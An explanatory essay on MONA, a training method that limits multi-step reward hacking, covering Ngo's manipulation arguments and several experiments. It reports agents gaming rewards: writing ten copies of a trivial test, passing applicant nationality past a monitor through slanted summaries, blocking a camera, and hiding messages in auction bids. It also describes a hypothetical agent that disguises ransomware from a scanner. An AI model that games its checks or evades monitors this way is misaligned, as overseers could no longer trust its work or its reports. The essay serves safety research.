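Shah later gave an example of a mistake that stays small. An agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive overseer approves its click on the menu. The agent's next step should be to go back, and the overseer, who can see what has happened so far, is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The agent wastes a few clicks but still books the table.

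Experiments with imperfect ratings have so far mostly tested this milder kind of mistake. In Camera Dropbox, a simple grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to perfect forecasts, and a fully myopic agent did the task less reliably as the noise increased. Even with a lot of noise, letting the agent plan a few steps ahead could restore good performance without making it block the camera.

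In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect forecasts with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with perfect forecasts. Errors in approval made this agent ineffective, the kind of failure Shah would expect. But Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and an agent this incapable would rarely manage to exploit the camera anyway. Heath left for future work the correlated and deliberately misleading errors that would test Demski's worry.

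### A novel and a rocket

Ngo argued that an overseer couldn't rely on missing the agent's tricks, because forecasts good enough to train a useful agent would also allow manipulation. In his example, developers train an agent to write bestselling novels but let it submit only one paragraph at a time, which they assume is too little to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a good novel containing pro-AI propaganda and submits an innocent first paragraph.

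The overseer has to rate the first paragraph by the book it will lead to, so they predict the rest of the book. The prediction contains the propaganda, which sways the overseer a little, and they rate the paragraph slightly higher than it deserves. Training then reinforces the thinking that produced the paragraph, including the plan to manipulate the overseer.

Ngo argued that the overseer might have to predict what the propaganda says, not just that it is coming, because the propaganda might be part of what makes the book a bestseller. To find out whether it is, the overseer would have to study it closely enough to understand its effect on readers. Ngo's opponents also could not assume that the overseer recognizes manipulation in advance and penalizes it. An overseer who could do that could also penalize it under ordinary training, so myopic training would have no advantage.

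If the overseer's forecasts are instead too vague to reproduce the propaganda, Ngo argued, they are also too vague to train a capable agent. Suppose an agent is building a rocket in a simulation and makes a particular kind of bolt months before the rocket needs it. The overseer can reward this only if they can foresee that the rocket will need that kind of bolt. Engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does, since a speech can still win people over with a third of its sentences missing. So as forecasts get vaguer, the overseer will probably become unable to reward making the right bolts before they become unable to reward the propaganda. Ngo didn't rule out forecasts detailed enough for the rocket and too vague for manipulation, but he thought them unlikely.

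The company's overseer was in the position that Ngo thought unlikely. They foresaw the launch well enough to give preparing a rating of 9, but they didn't foresee the false sales figure. With more precise forecasts, they might have foreseen the figure and believed it. They might also have missed the launch and told the agent to sell if their forecasts had been vaguer.

### How much the overseer has to foresee

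In Ngo's example, the overseer has to predict that the novel will contain propaganda. They can do so only by predicting what this particular agent will write, because the first paragraph is innocent and could just as well begin an honest book. Farquhar and colleagues describe a form of approval in which the overseer asks how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. An overseer who imagines their own continuation of the novel won't predict the agent's propaganda. The paragraph earns credit only for a book that the overseer could have written, so Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest kinds of approval and also the most restrictive. For the same reason, it would be a poor way to train an agent to write better than its overseer.

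A looser form of forecast is expected to be right more often. The overseer assumes that the agent will keep working and predicts how useful the present action will be, without seeing what the agent does next. The argument that this is practical is that evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with it and carrying it out.

If that is right, the rocket is less of a problem than Ngo supposed. An overseer in January may not know which bolts a rocket will need in June, but the agent can first submit a design that gives the load on every joint, and engineers can check it. The overseer then only has to compare each bolt with a drawing they have already approved. Managers in engineering firms routinely sign orders for parts they could not have specified themselves. The same method would work for the novel if the agent submitted an outline first, because the overseer could judge each paragraph against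 the outline without imagining the whole text.

Under this method, the agent can still manipulate the overseer by putting propaganda into the design document or the outline. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make one-step reward hacks more likely. They also analyze the agent's incentives and find that it still gains by making a human rater believe that the present action will turn out well. It no longer gains by preparing tricks that would raise later ratings. The overseer therefore has to resist persuasion in a single document, which they can reread, show to colleagues and check against other evidence. That is easier than resisting an influence spread over a whole book, though a very persuasive agent might still succeed with one document.

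Some good plans can't be explained in advance to anyone who would have to approve them. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, top players at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent to learn such a move through MONA. Ngo's argument about the rocket is correct for plans like this.

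Shah's answer was to make the overseer stronger than the agent. In *iterated amplification*, a person works with many copies of an AI system to answer questions that none of them could answer alone, and the group then oversees the training of the next system. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge and one debater together oversee the other. Such a group is too slow to do the agent's job, but it can rate the actions of a fast agent. The agent could still surprise people with new strategies, if the group would have found them given enough time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise suggests that overseers might be able to give high-quality approval even to superhuman systems.

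Shah conceded that this answer has a limit, because developers who want an agent more capable than its overseer have to hope that it correctly applies what it has learned to problems the overseer can't judge. Shah didn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training at achieving this. Ngo replied that he too had mostly been thinking of overseers more intelligent than their agents, and that the answer depended on what happens during amplification.

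A stronger overseer should certainly foresee more bolts. Its ability to resist propaganda is less certain, because an overseer made of many assistants has the structure that worried Demski. If the assistants are copies of one AI system, they probably share its blind spots, and an argument that fools one may fool them all.

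## What training on foresight approval removes and what it leaves

An overseer's blind spots do less damage if training gives the agent no reason to look for them. To test whether training could work this way, Farquhar and colleagues made two changes to ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained agents in three settings where the researchers already knew what cheating would look like.

### From the ordinary objective to MONA's

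In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Myopic training drops everything after the first term:

r₀

MONA keeps the first term and adds the overseer's approval of the action:

r₀ + M(s,a)

Here r₀ is the reward that the agent receives at once, and M(s,a) is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. In the company with the prototype, the three objectives favour three different actions in state A:

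| Action in state A | Ordinary objective | Myopic objective | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the design | 5 | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Prepare to manufacture | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Rig the sales software | 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The ordinary agent still rigs the software, and the MONA agent still prepares. The purely myopic agent sells, because only selling earns an immediate reward.

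Both the ordinary agent and the MONA agent take the future into account. The ordinary agent learns to do so by trial and error, because training reinforces early actions that lead to reward later, whether or not anybody understands why they do. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight via optimization". The MONA agent's foresight comes entirely from the overseer's ratings, which they call "foresight via reward".

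The change to the training program is small. Developers let the agent work through whole tasks, split the record of each task into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and pass the result to a standard algorithm. A single score for each step can cover both the immediate reward and the approval.

### What the agent can gain by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect of this change with a theorem about *control incentives*. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a score the agent is trained to maximize.

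In ordinary training, an action affects the next situation, which affects both the reward there and the situation after that, and so on to the end of the task. All the later rewards count toward the action's score, so the agent can gain by influencing any later situation or reward. Under MONA, the score counts only the immediate reward and the approval, both of which depend on the situation the action immediately leads to. The action may still change what happens ten steps later, but those later events don't affect its score.

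The theorem therefore implies that the agent has a reason to influence its present reward and approval, but not later ones. If the company's agent ever reached state C, MONA would still train it to collect the reward from the false reading, because that reward would be immediate.

The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows from how the diagram is drawn. The theorem is useful to a developer only as far as the diagram matches the real training process. The diagram has no arrow from later events to the present approval. Farquhar and colleagues added such an arrow in one experiment by letting a frozen model finish the task and using the result as approval, and multi-step hacking came back. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and an agent may have motives that its training never rewarded.

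### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

In a *single-step reward hack*, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user's mistaken belief to win a good rating. In a *multi-step reward hack*, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as rigging the sales software and then collecting the false reading.

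A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. An agent that writes a long program in one go takes one step, while an agent that tests the first half before writing the rest takes at least two. Developers therefore have some control over which hacks count as single-step, because they can change how much the agent does before it gets feedback.

MONA is useful only if single-step hacks are easier to deal with than multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons to think they are. An agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer with a single action than with a long sequence. Over several steps, it can use the early ones to corrupt the evidence by which people judge the later ones, as in the rigged software example. It can also reach situations that no human has experienced, where ratings are less reliable. And if developers choose the size of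 the steps, they can limit how much harm any one step could do.

Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument, and it has exceptions. An overseer might find it harder to judge a single step that rewrites a whole operating system than twenty small edits to a web page. They advise making each step no larger than people can judge accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to cause unacceptable damage. Nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

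### Ten copies of an easy test

In each main comparison between ordinary training and MONA, both types of agent would receive the same score for the same behaviour at each step. The MONA agents had no better-informed overseer and no extra warnings, so any difference in what the agents learn comes from whether later scores also reinforce earlier steps.

In the first experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google DeepMind, and it wrote short programs. It first read a problem and wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, then wrote the program. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 based on whether each was valid and correct, but not on whether together they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

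The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept another 500 for evaluation. Each problem also had ten to twenty proper tests, which they used to measure how good the programs really were. Because Gemini could already solve most problems of this kind, they instructed it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They concede that this probably had subtle effects on what the model tried during training.

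After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agents were cheating heavily. For one problem, an agent had to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. It then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. This program passed every test and was shorter than one that sorted the list. Later in training, the agents settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always gave the same answer.

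The first signs appeared earlier, when the programs still looked reasonable. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent's tests used only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a text of one space. When the MONA agent was later given the sorting problem, it sorted the list.

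Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds for each method. The ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they wrote themselves, while the MONA agents did better on the proper tests. The MONA agents also tried writing easy tests during training, but they didn't learn to rely on them because the later reward for passing the tests never reinforced the choice of tests.

This is good evidence that MONA removed the incentive to cheat, but weaker evidence that foresight approval can guide an agent toward a distant goal. The frozen model scored ten copies of a correct test as highly as ten varied ones, so MONA gave the agent no reason to prefer varied tests. The agent presumably wrote them because Gemini already tended to. An overseer who wanted better coverage than Gemini provided by default would have had to reward it.

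### Loans and a forbidden clue

The second experiment used the same model to decide on synthetic loan applications. Each applicant was either English or Welsh. Whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct decision in 70 per cent of cases, while their nationality predicted it every time. The developers in this scenario wanted the agent to ignore nationality, even though using it would earn more reward.

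The agent first wrote a summary of the application. A monitor, another frozen copy of the model, deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. The agent then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the application, and received 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that used only income and expenses could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 points for its decisions, while one that knew every applicant's nationality could average 1.

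Ordinary agents soon exceeded the 0.4 limit and came close to perfect scores. The monitor detected almost nothing, with average penalties below 0.002, because the agents had found a way to pass the nationality from the summary to the decision without mentioning it. The MONA agents scored about as well as an agent can without knowing the nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues checked whether nationality was driving the decisions by changing only the stated nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. The pattern was the same across the five random seeds for each method.

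The researchers also tested whether the ordinary agents were using a multi-step hack by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen model and letting it make the decisions. Early in training, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the agent. The summaries were slanted enough to sway an outside reader, so the agent needed little coordination between its two steps. Later the agent did much better than the frozen model, which suggests that how it wrote summaries and how it read them had adapted to each other. MONA prevented both versions of the hack because summaries received no credit for the decisions that followed.

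The ordinary agents might have hidden the nationality even if the monitor hadn't punished them for mentioning it. The April 2025 revision of the paper describes a run in which the researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning it and still passed it on indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality in such a setting, and that this shaped what it tried during training. The reward for correct decisions was apparently enough to produce the hidden signal, so a developer could get one without training against a monitor.

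### Unlearning a trick with the camera

The third setting, the grid game Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans and more realistic forecasts than the other two. The agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, up to a limit of 50 steps. Normally the episode ends when the camera sees the first box go in, so blocking the camera lets the agent push in both boxes and raises the possible score from just under 1 to almost 2.

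To simulate a far-sighted overseer, Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy for a corrected reward that subtracts a point for a second box. They then rated each of the agent's actions by the long-run value that policy could still achieve afterward. These ratings resemble an overseer's judgments of long-range plans much more closely than the test scores in the coding experiment do.

With these ratings and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. When it optimized over enough steps, it blocked the camera.

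The researchers also tried removing approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided the trick better than an agent with very noisy approval. They take this as support for their account of how MONA works, in which the short horizon provides most of the safety and the approval most of the competence. A developer who can get only very poor forecasts might therefore be safer with none.

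In another variation, the grid had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the trick required more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without cheating. A developer could in principle use this relationship to choose a planning horizon, but would need to know how many steps the shortest dangerous trick would take. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

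A repeat of the basic experiment used a small neural network in place of a table of values. The MONA network never cheated. According to Heath, who analysed the released data, the network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating in 91.5 per cent of episodes and doing what the designers intended in 7.7 per cent.

Given these results, MONA might still work mainly by keeping agents from discovering the trick, which would offer little protection with a language model that had read about thousands of tricks before training began. So Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs from a network that blocked the camera every time. MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task, with similar results in all three trials. Since the network had fully learned the trick before these runs began, the improvement must have come from the incentives.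 This is the most informative of the gridworld results, though it used perfect forecasts and a very simple trick.

A fourth setting did not show whether MONA prevents collusion, because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes by hiding messages in their bids, but eventually returned to bidding honestly, just as they did under MONA.

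### Planning a few steps ahead

MONA and ordinary training are two ends of a scale. Between them is a version that Farquhar and colleagues call *M-step myopia*, in which the agent adds up its immediate rewards over a fixed number of steps and the overseer's approval takes care of everything later. For a horizon of k steps, and leaving out discounting, the agent maximizes:

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ + approval at the end of the k steps

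With k = 1, this is the MONA objective. A larger k lets the agent discover more for itself, which helps when the overseer's forecasts are poor, but it also lets the agent discover longer hacks. In the company's case, a horizon of two steps is already too long, because rigging the software and collecting the false reading earns 0 + 100, while preparing and launching earns 0 + 10.

Approval appears only once in this formula, at the end, because adding it up at every step would count the same future benefits repeatedly. Suppose the company can keep preparing indefinitely, and the overseer gives each further day of preparation a 9 and launching a 10. An agent that adds up approvals over a five-day horizon gets 5 × 9 = 45 for preparing on all five days, but only 9 + 10 = 19 for preparing once and then launching, so it never launches. If approval counts only at the end, preparing on all five days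 is worth 9 and launching is worth 10, so the agent launches.

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflating reward and value. They prove in a single example that even a little of it can be disastrous, and they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit the most rewarding situations and can linger in promising situations that are not rewarding in themselves.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward model learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, apparently because people watching could see the agent getting closer to the key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

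Marklund and colleagues also show how developers can make this mistake without noticing. Suppose people compare pairs of single moves and prefer the one that leads to better long-run prospects. Given enough data, the standard method for learning a reward from comparisons then recovers the long-run value of each situation instead of its reward. An agent that adds up this value over a long task may end up on the ladder.

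Descriptions of MONA differ on whether approval is counted once or at every step. The main text of the MONA paper counts it once, but the appendix describes the gridworld program as adding approval to the reward before planning several steps ahead, which, taken literally, would count it at every step. Heath's formula for the objective also adds up approval over the horizon. The two versions are identical at a horizon of one step, so the main results are unaffected, but they could produce quite different agents at longer horizons. Anyone who builds on this work would need to check which version the program uses.

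Even with approval counted correctly, a horizon of several steps is harder to reason about than one step. If an agent looks two steps ahead, its choice today depends on what it expects to do tomorrow, and tomorrow's choice will depend on rewards the day after. Those rewards can therefore influence today's choice even though they lie beyond today's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less dangerous than optimizing over the whole task, but they find the effect hard to predict.

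A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, either. They give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This can happen if one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gives −1, 10 and −100, since the first path is better after one step but worse after two. Because this kind of luck is always possible, there is no general proof that MONA rules out hacks beyond a certain length.

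### Cheating within a single step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer from a list, instead of solving the problem. The researchers removed the incentive to do this with the penalty for long programs, an ordinary fix that required them to know about the trick. Winning the overseer's approval with a misleading design document is also a single-step hack.

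This limitation matters more now than when Farquhar and colleagues published the method. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that current agents commonly cheat. The agents write the test answers into their programs, exploit the tests, and sometimes reason openly about how to fool the grader.

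MONA would help only if the hack takes more than one step. If the agent writes the expected answers into a program in a single edit, MONA leaves the incentive to do so in place. If it first weakens a test file and later submits a bad program that passes, MONA removes the reward for weakening the file, unless the overseer mistakes that edit for an improvement.

More precise feedback about individual steps does not replace myopic training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on text versions of small grid games, each with a visible score and a hidden one. In one game, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. The hidden score always penalizes this, but the visible score does so only when a supervisor is present. The models did badly on both scores before training. After training, the largest model scored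 about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one.

Çağatan and Zhao suspected that their training method was too crude because it judged each attempt only as a whole. They switched to one that compares different actions taken from the same situation, which gives the model better information about which steps helped. The models still learned the same shortcut. The researchers think the models found it so quickly that they never tried the safe route, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

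The finer method still gives an action credit for rewards that come after it, which MONA prevents, so this was not a test of MONA. Finer credit assignment helps an agent work out which of its steps produced a reward, including a reward it should never have received. Under MONA, the outcome in Absent Supervisor would still depend on how the overseer rated the step onto the forbidden square. An overseer who considered only the visible score would approve that step whenever no supervisor was there.

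Most research on training language-model agents is moving in the other direction. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the field's central problem as distributing one final reward over thousands of earlier words and actions. Solving that problem would make agents more capable and probably also better at learning multi-step hacks. Tests of MONA on language models have not gone much beyond the original two-step tasks, and Heath's follow-up used only the gridworld.

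### What MONA costs in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually score lower on the measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because only the ordinary agent is trained to maximize the total. This was an advantage in the coding experiment, where the measured reward was wrong and the MONA agents wrote better programs. But Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings so that ordinary training would go wrong, so their results don't show how much MONA would lose on a task where the reward is sound and the best strategy is hard to foresee.

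AlphaGo found move 37 in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good even if nobody understands it. In most other work, the reward is only a rough measure of what people want. When an agent gets a very high score through a strategy that nobody understands, it may have found a brilliant strategy or a flaw in the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people will always be able to tell which. MONA is designed to prevent agents from learning the harmful strategies, but it also prevents them from learning the brilliant ones.

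They illustrate the other side of the trade with an agent that developers train to make money using a computer. Suppose it discovers that it can make money by sending people ransomware, and a program that scans outgoing code catches it. If the developers penalize the agent for what the scanner detects and continue with ordinary training, the agent may learn to disguise the code instead of giving up the scheme. The scanner would then detect nothing, and the problem would appear to be solved. Under MONA, disguising the code is rewarded only if it looks like a good idea to the overseer, who doesn't need to have anticipated that form of disguise.

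Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. For systems like those of early 2025, they recommend trying better monitoring before any method with drawbacks as large as MONA's. They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Such developers might reasonably accept a less capable agent. For most commercial work, a developer would first want to know how much less capable MONA would make the agent, which depends heavily on how far ahead the overseer can see.

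## Approval based on markets, simulations and trained models

An overseer who can't see far enough ahead could pay forecasters, run the agent's plan in a simulator, or train another model to predict results. Better forecasts would let MONA produce a more capable agent, but they can also include the gain from a trick that the overseer would never have noticed.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval and rank them roughly from safest to least safe, based on how much a rating depends on the outcome the agent achieves. They expect more dependence to raise measured reward, partly through reward hacks, and to reduce safety. Most of the ranking rests on argument, and they left testing it in a realistic setting to future work.

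### Six ratings of the same trick

In the company with the prototype, preparing to manufacture is worth 9, and rigging the sales software is worth 90 by the measured reward. The overseer doesn't realize that rigging is fraud. Suppose also that someone has to open the sales report in state C before the false figure counts.

| Source of the rating | What goes into it | Approval of rigging |
|---|---|---|
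| The overseer's own plan | How the overseer would finish the job | 0 |
| The overseer's estimate of the action's value | How useful the action looks if the agent carries on | 1 |
| A more powerful predictor | What forecasters expect the agent to score | up to 90 |
| Simulation, with the overseer finishing | The score the overseer gets | 90 × the chance that the overseer opens the report |
| Simulation, with the agent finishing | The score the agent gets in the simulator | 90 if the simulator includes the software, otherwise 0 |
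| Full replay | The score the agent gets in the real world | 90 |

An overseer who rates actions by how well they fit the overseer's own plan gives rigging a score of 0, because the altered software is not useful to that plan. The agent can still gain by misdescribing what it has done.

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used estimates of an action's value. They consider these quite safe because the overseer still approves an action only after seeing why it helps. But an overseer might not be that strict. For example, an agent might ask for the administrator's password to every computer in the company. An overseer who imagined a very capable agent finishing the job might rate this request highly without being able to name any use for the password, even if they would hardly need it to finish the job alone.

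Ratings based on simulation can reflect facts that the overseer doesn't know. In one version, the overseer takes over after the agent's action, in a simulator or in the real world, and the reward they then get becomes the rating. If the overseer has a chance p of opening the sales report in state C, rigging is rated 90p, which is more than the 9 for preparing when p is above 0.1. The overseer can complete the fraud without understanding it. The agent can also raise p, for example by leaving a reminder to check the latest sales, which is the kind of nudge Farquhar and colleagues warn about. The method still gives no credit for a trick that the overseer would almost never complete by accident.

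If the agent finishes the job in the simulator, it can open the report every time. A perfect simulator therefore creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining protection comes from what the simulator leaves out. If it models the customers but not the reporting software, rigging the report earns no reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing but think it gives up most of MONA's benefits.

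In a full replay, the overseer watches what really happens and calculates the same ratings that ordinary reinforcement learning would have used. Training is still myopic in form, because it reinforces each action only by its own rating, but MONA then has no benefit.

The ranking is only approximate. Rigging scores 90 if traders in a market foresee the false figure, but 4.5 if an overseer in a simulation has a 1 in 20 chance of opening the report. The simulation is safer against this trick, even though it ranks lower.

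Letting the overseer see only the immediate result of each action before rating it seems harmless. Shah recommended this for computer-using agents in the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. An overseer who sees that a click has opened the wrong page won't approve of the click. The agent could exploit this only with a trick that pays off within one step, and MONA doesn't prevent such tricks anyway.

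### Why an accurate market can reward a trick

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts whose payout depends on a later result, so a contract's price reflects what they expect. In the loan experiment, a contract could pay whatever reward the agent earns for its decision on an application.

Suppose a trader notices that applications with unusually gloomy summaries usually end in correct rejections. The trader buys contracts on those applications until the price is close to 1. If the overseer uses these prices as ratings, a gloomy summary gets almost 1 and a neutral one gets about 0.4. Training then teaches the agent to slant its summaries.

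The overseer has rewarded a trick without knowing it. The trader may not know either, since they only need to notice that gloomy summaries predict high rewards. A trader who does work out that the summaries conceal nationality has no reason to mention it, because the contract pays for predicting the reward, not for asking whether the agent deserved it. Farquhar and colleagues use the loan task to make this point and describe it as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people you hire to serve your interests. The overseer could question a team of researchers more easily than a market, but would still depend on them to mention anything suspicious.

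This is foresight approval, because traders set the price before the agent decides. But earlier results still affect the price, because traders who ignored the slant last month lost money and will have learned from it. The better the market works, the closer its prices come to the Q-values of the measured reward. Ngo's argument then applies in full, and an agent that takes the highest-priced action at every step is optimal for the measured reward, so it uses tricks whenever they increase that reward.

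A commenter on the blog post worried that traders might correctly guess that an agent's steps would lead to a good result without understanding how. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that, with a market, it is no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the agent's strategy.

The MONA researchers' position on markets has shifted. Their January 2025 blog post lists prediction markets and large forecasting exercises among the permitted sources of approval. The paper lists markets too, because a forecast doesn't use the actual outcome of the agent's action. By April 2025 the researchers had ruled out having a human take a highly accurate prediction of the future, from a market or another kind of simulator, and rate how much they like the predicted outcome. They explained that MONA is supposed to let the future influence training only through paths that a trusted human can imagine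 and approve of.

The stricter rule fits better with the reason MONA works, and it still seems to leave some uses for markets. The engineers in the coastal town could use a market to predict how far the sea will rise in thirty years, then work out for themselves what that means for the salt marsh. But it would be a mistake to approve whichever proposal the market predicts will lead to the fewest recorded floods, because that might be a proposal to move the tide gauges uphill, which would lower the count without preventing any flooding.

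### Letting a frozen model finish the job

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on a measured result in the loan task. In the main experiment, a model rated each summary by reading it. In this version, a model that training did not change used the summary to decide on the loan, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic.

If a frozen model makes the decision, the agent can't benefit from a private code with its future self. But Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent quickly learned to influence the frozen model. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The researchers confirmed this with the same nationality swap as in the main experiment.

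This kind of slant can be subtle, as in two summaries by an agent trained in the ordinary way. Both describe a 38-year-old teacher who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The agent wrote that a Welsh applicant has a very low debt-to-income ratio, but that an otherwise identical English applicant has very little disposable income and an extremely low margin that needs careful consideration. Neither summary mentions nationality. In other cases, the agent made a fairly good application look doubtful by pointing out what was missing from it, such as a credit history.

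The approval for a summary in the frozen-model experiment was, in effect:

M(s,a) = the expected reward if the frozen model takes over after action a

The same quantity appears in the theorem about a fallible expert. A person's estimate of it leaves out anything they fail to foresee. Developers can instead measure it by letting the model act, but the result then includes every weakness of that model, such as being easily swayed by tone, and the agent gets the most approval by exploiting those weaknesses.

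The measurement also turns a two-step hack into a single-step one from the agent's point of view. The two steps are slanting the summary and then making a biased decision, and MONA normally gives the summary no credit for the decision that follows. Here the frozen model makes that decision before the summary is scored.

In the comments on the blog post, a member of the MONA project described a similar idea for making a model's written reasoning more faithful. A strong model writes part of the reasoning, a weaker one finishes the problem, and the result determines the strong model's reward. The proposer thought this would tie the reward more closely to real outcomes but might let the strong model manipulate the weak one into multi-step hacks. Another commenter added that the weak model would have to reject bad suggestions very reliably.

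Training the weak model to do the task better would not solve this. When someone suggested having a trusted weak model act on a strong model's advice, Farquhar and colleagues replied that a weak model trained to succeed will learn to accept all the advice. It then stops limiting what the strong model can do.

### Step scores computed from results

Developers of language models often use this kind of measurement deliberately. When a model solves a mathematical problem, it writes a series of steps, and checking the final answer doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Developers can train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to score each step. People can label the steps it learns from, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers often compute the labels from *rollouts*. They stop a solution after a given step, have a model complete it several times, and count how often it reaches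 the known answer:

step score = correct completions ÷ all completions

If six of eight completions are correct, the step scores 0.75. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes a cruder version, which scores the step 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise.

*Math-Shepherd* (2024) pioneered this kind of labelling, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Farquhar and colleagues cite it as an example of what approval must not include. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such a score as effectively a Q-value. The score therefore credits an early step for later success, much as ordinary reinforcement learning does, even if training considers only one step at a time.

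The score also depends on which model finishes the solution. *SCAN* (2025), a study of errors in these labels, points out that they measure the completing model's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step may score well because a strong model repairs it, and a correct step may score badly because a weak model fails later. In the loan experiment, too, a slanted summary earned a high rating because of how one particular model would read it.

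Rollout scores were a standard research tool in 2025 and 2026. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists rollouts, human labels and the judgment of another language model as the three mainstream ways to judge reasoning steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists related methods for code, translation, medicine and problems that include images. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which covers 56 core methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, treats rollouts as one of five main ways to assign credit. These papers cover published research, so they don't show how often companies use rollouts to train commercial models.

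Many developers don't score individual steps. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, compares the final results of several attempts at the same problem and gives every word in an attempt the same credit. That credit depends on outcomes even more directly than rollout scores do.

A variant called process advantage verifiers is especially similar to the arrangement that failed in the loan task. It combines the current model's success rate with a measure of how much a step improves a separate reference model's chance of success, according to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026). Training this way rewards an agent for writing steps that help the reference model succeed, whether or not a person could see why they help.

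Developers usually add up step scores over a whole solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a method called PURE, whose developers argued that a model could raise this total by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.9. Two extra steps that each score 0.9 bring the total to 4.7, even though the bad step is still there. PURE uses the lowest score among the remaining steps, so the padding doesn't help. Myopic training would also remove the incentive to pad, because it never adds up the scores, but each score would still contain the outcome information.

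Once training is complete, a process reward model can score a new step without any completions. Its score is then a forecast learned from results. It will reward a trick only if something in its training examples suggests that the trick produces good results, so keeping the model fixed gives some protection against tricks that the agent discovers later. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called PRIME that gives up this protection, because it keeps updating its reward model using the agent's own attempts and their final results. If the agent found a new trick that produced good results, the reward model could soon learn to approve of it.

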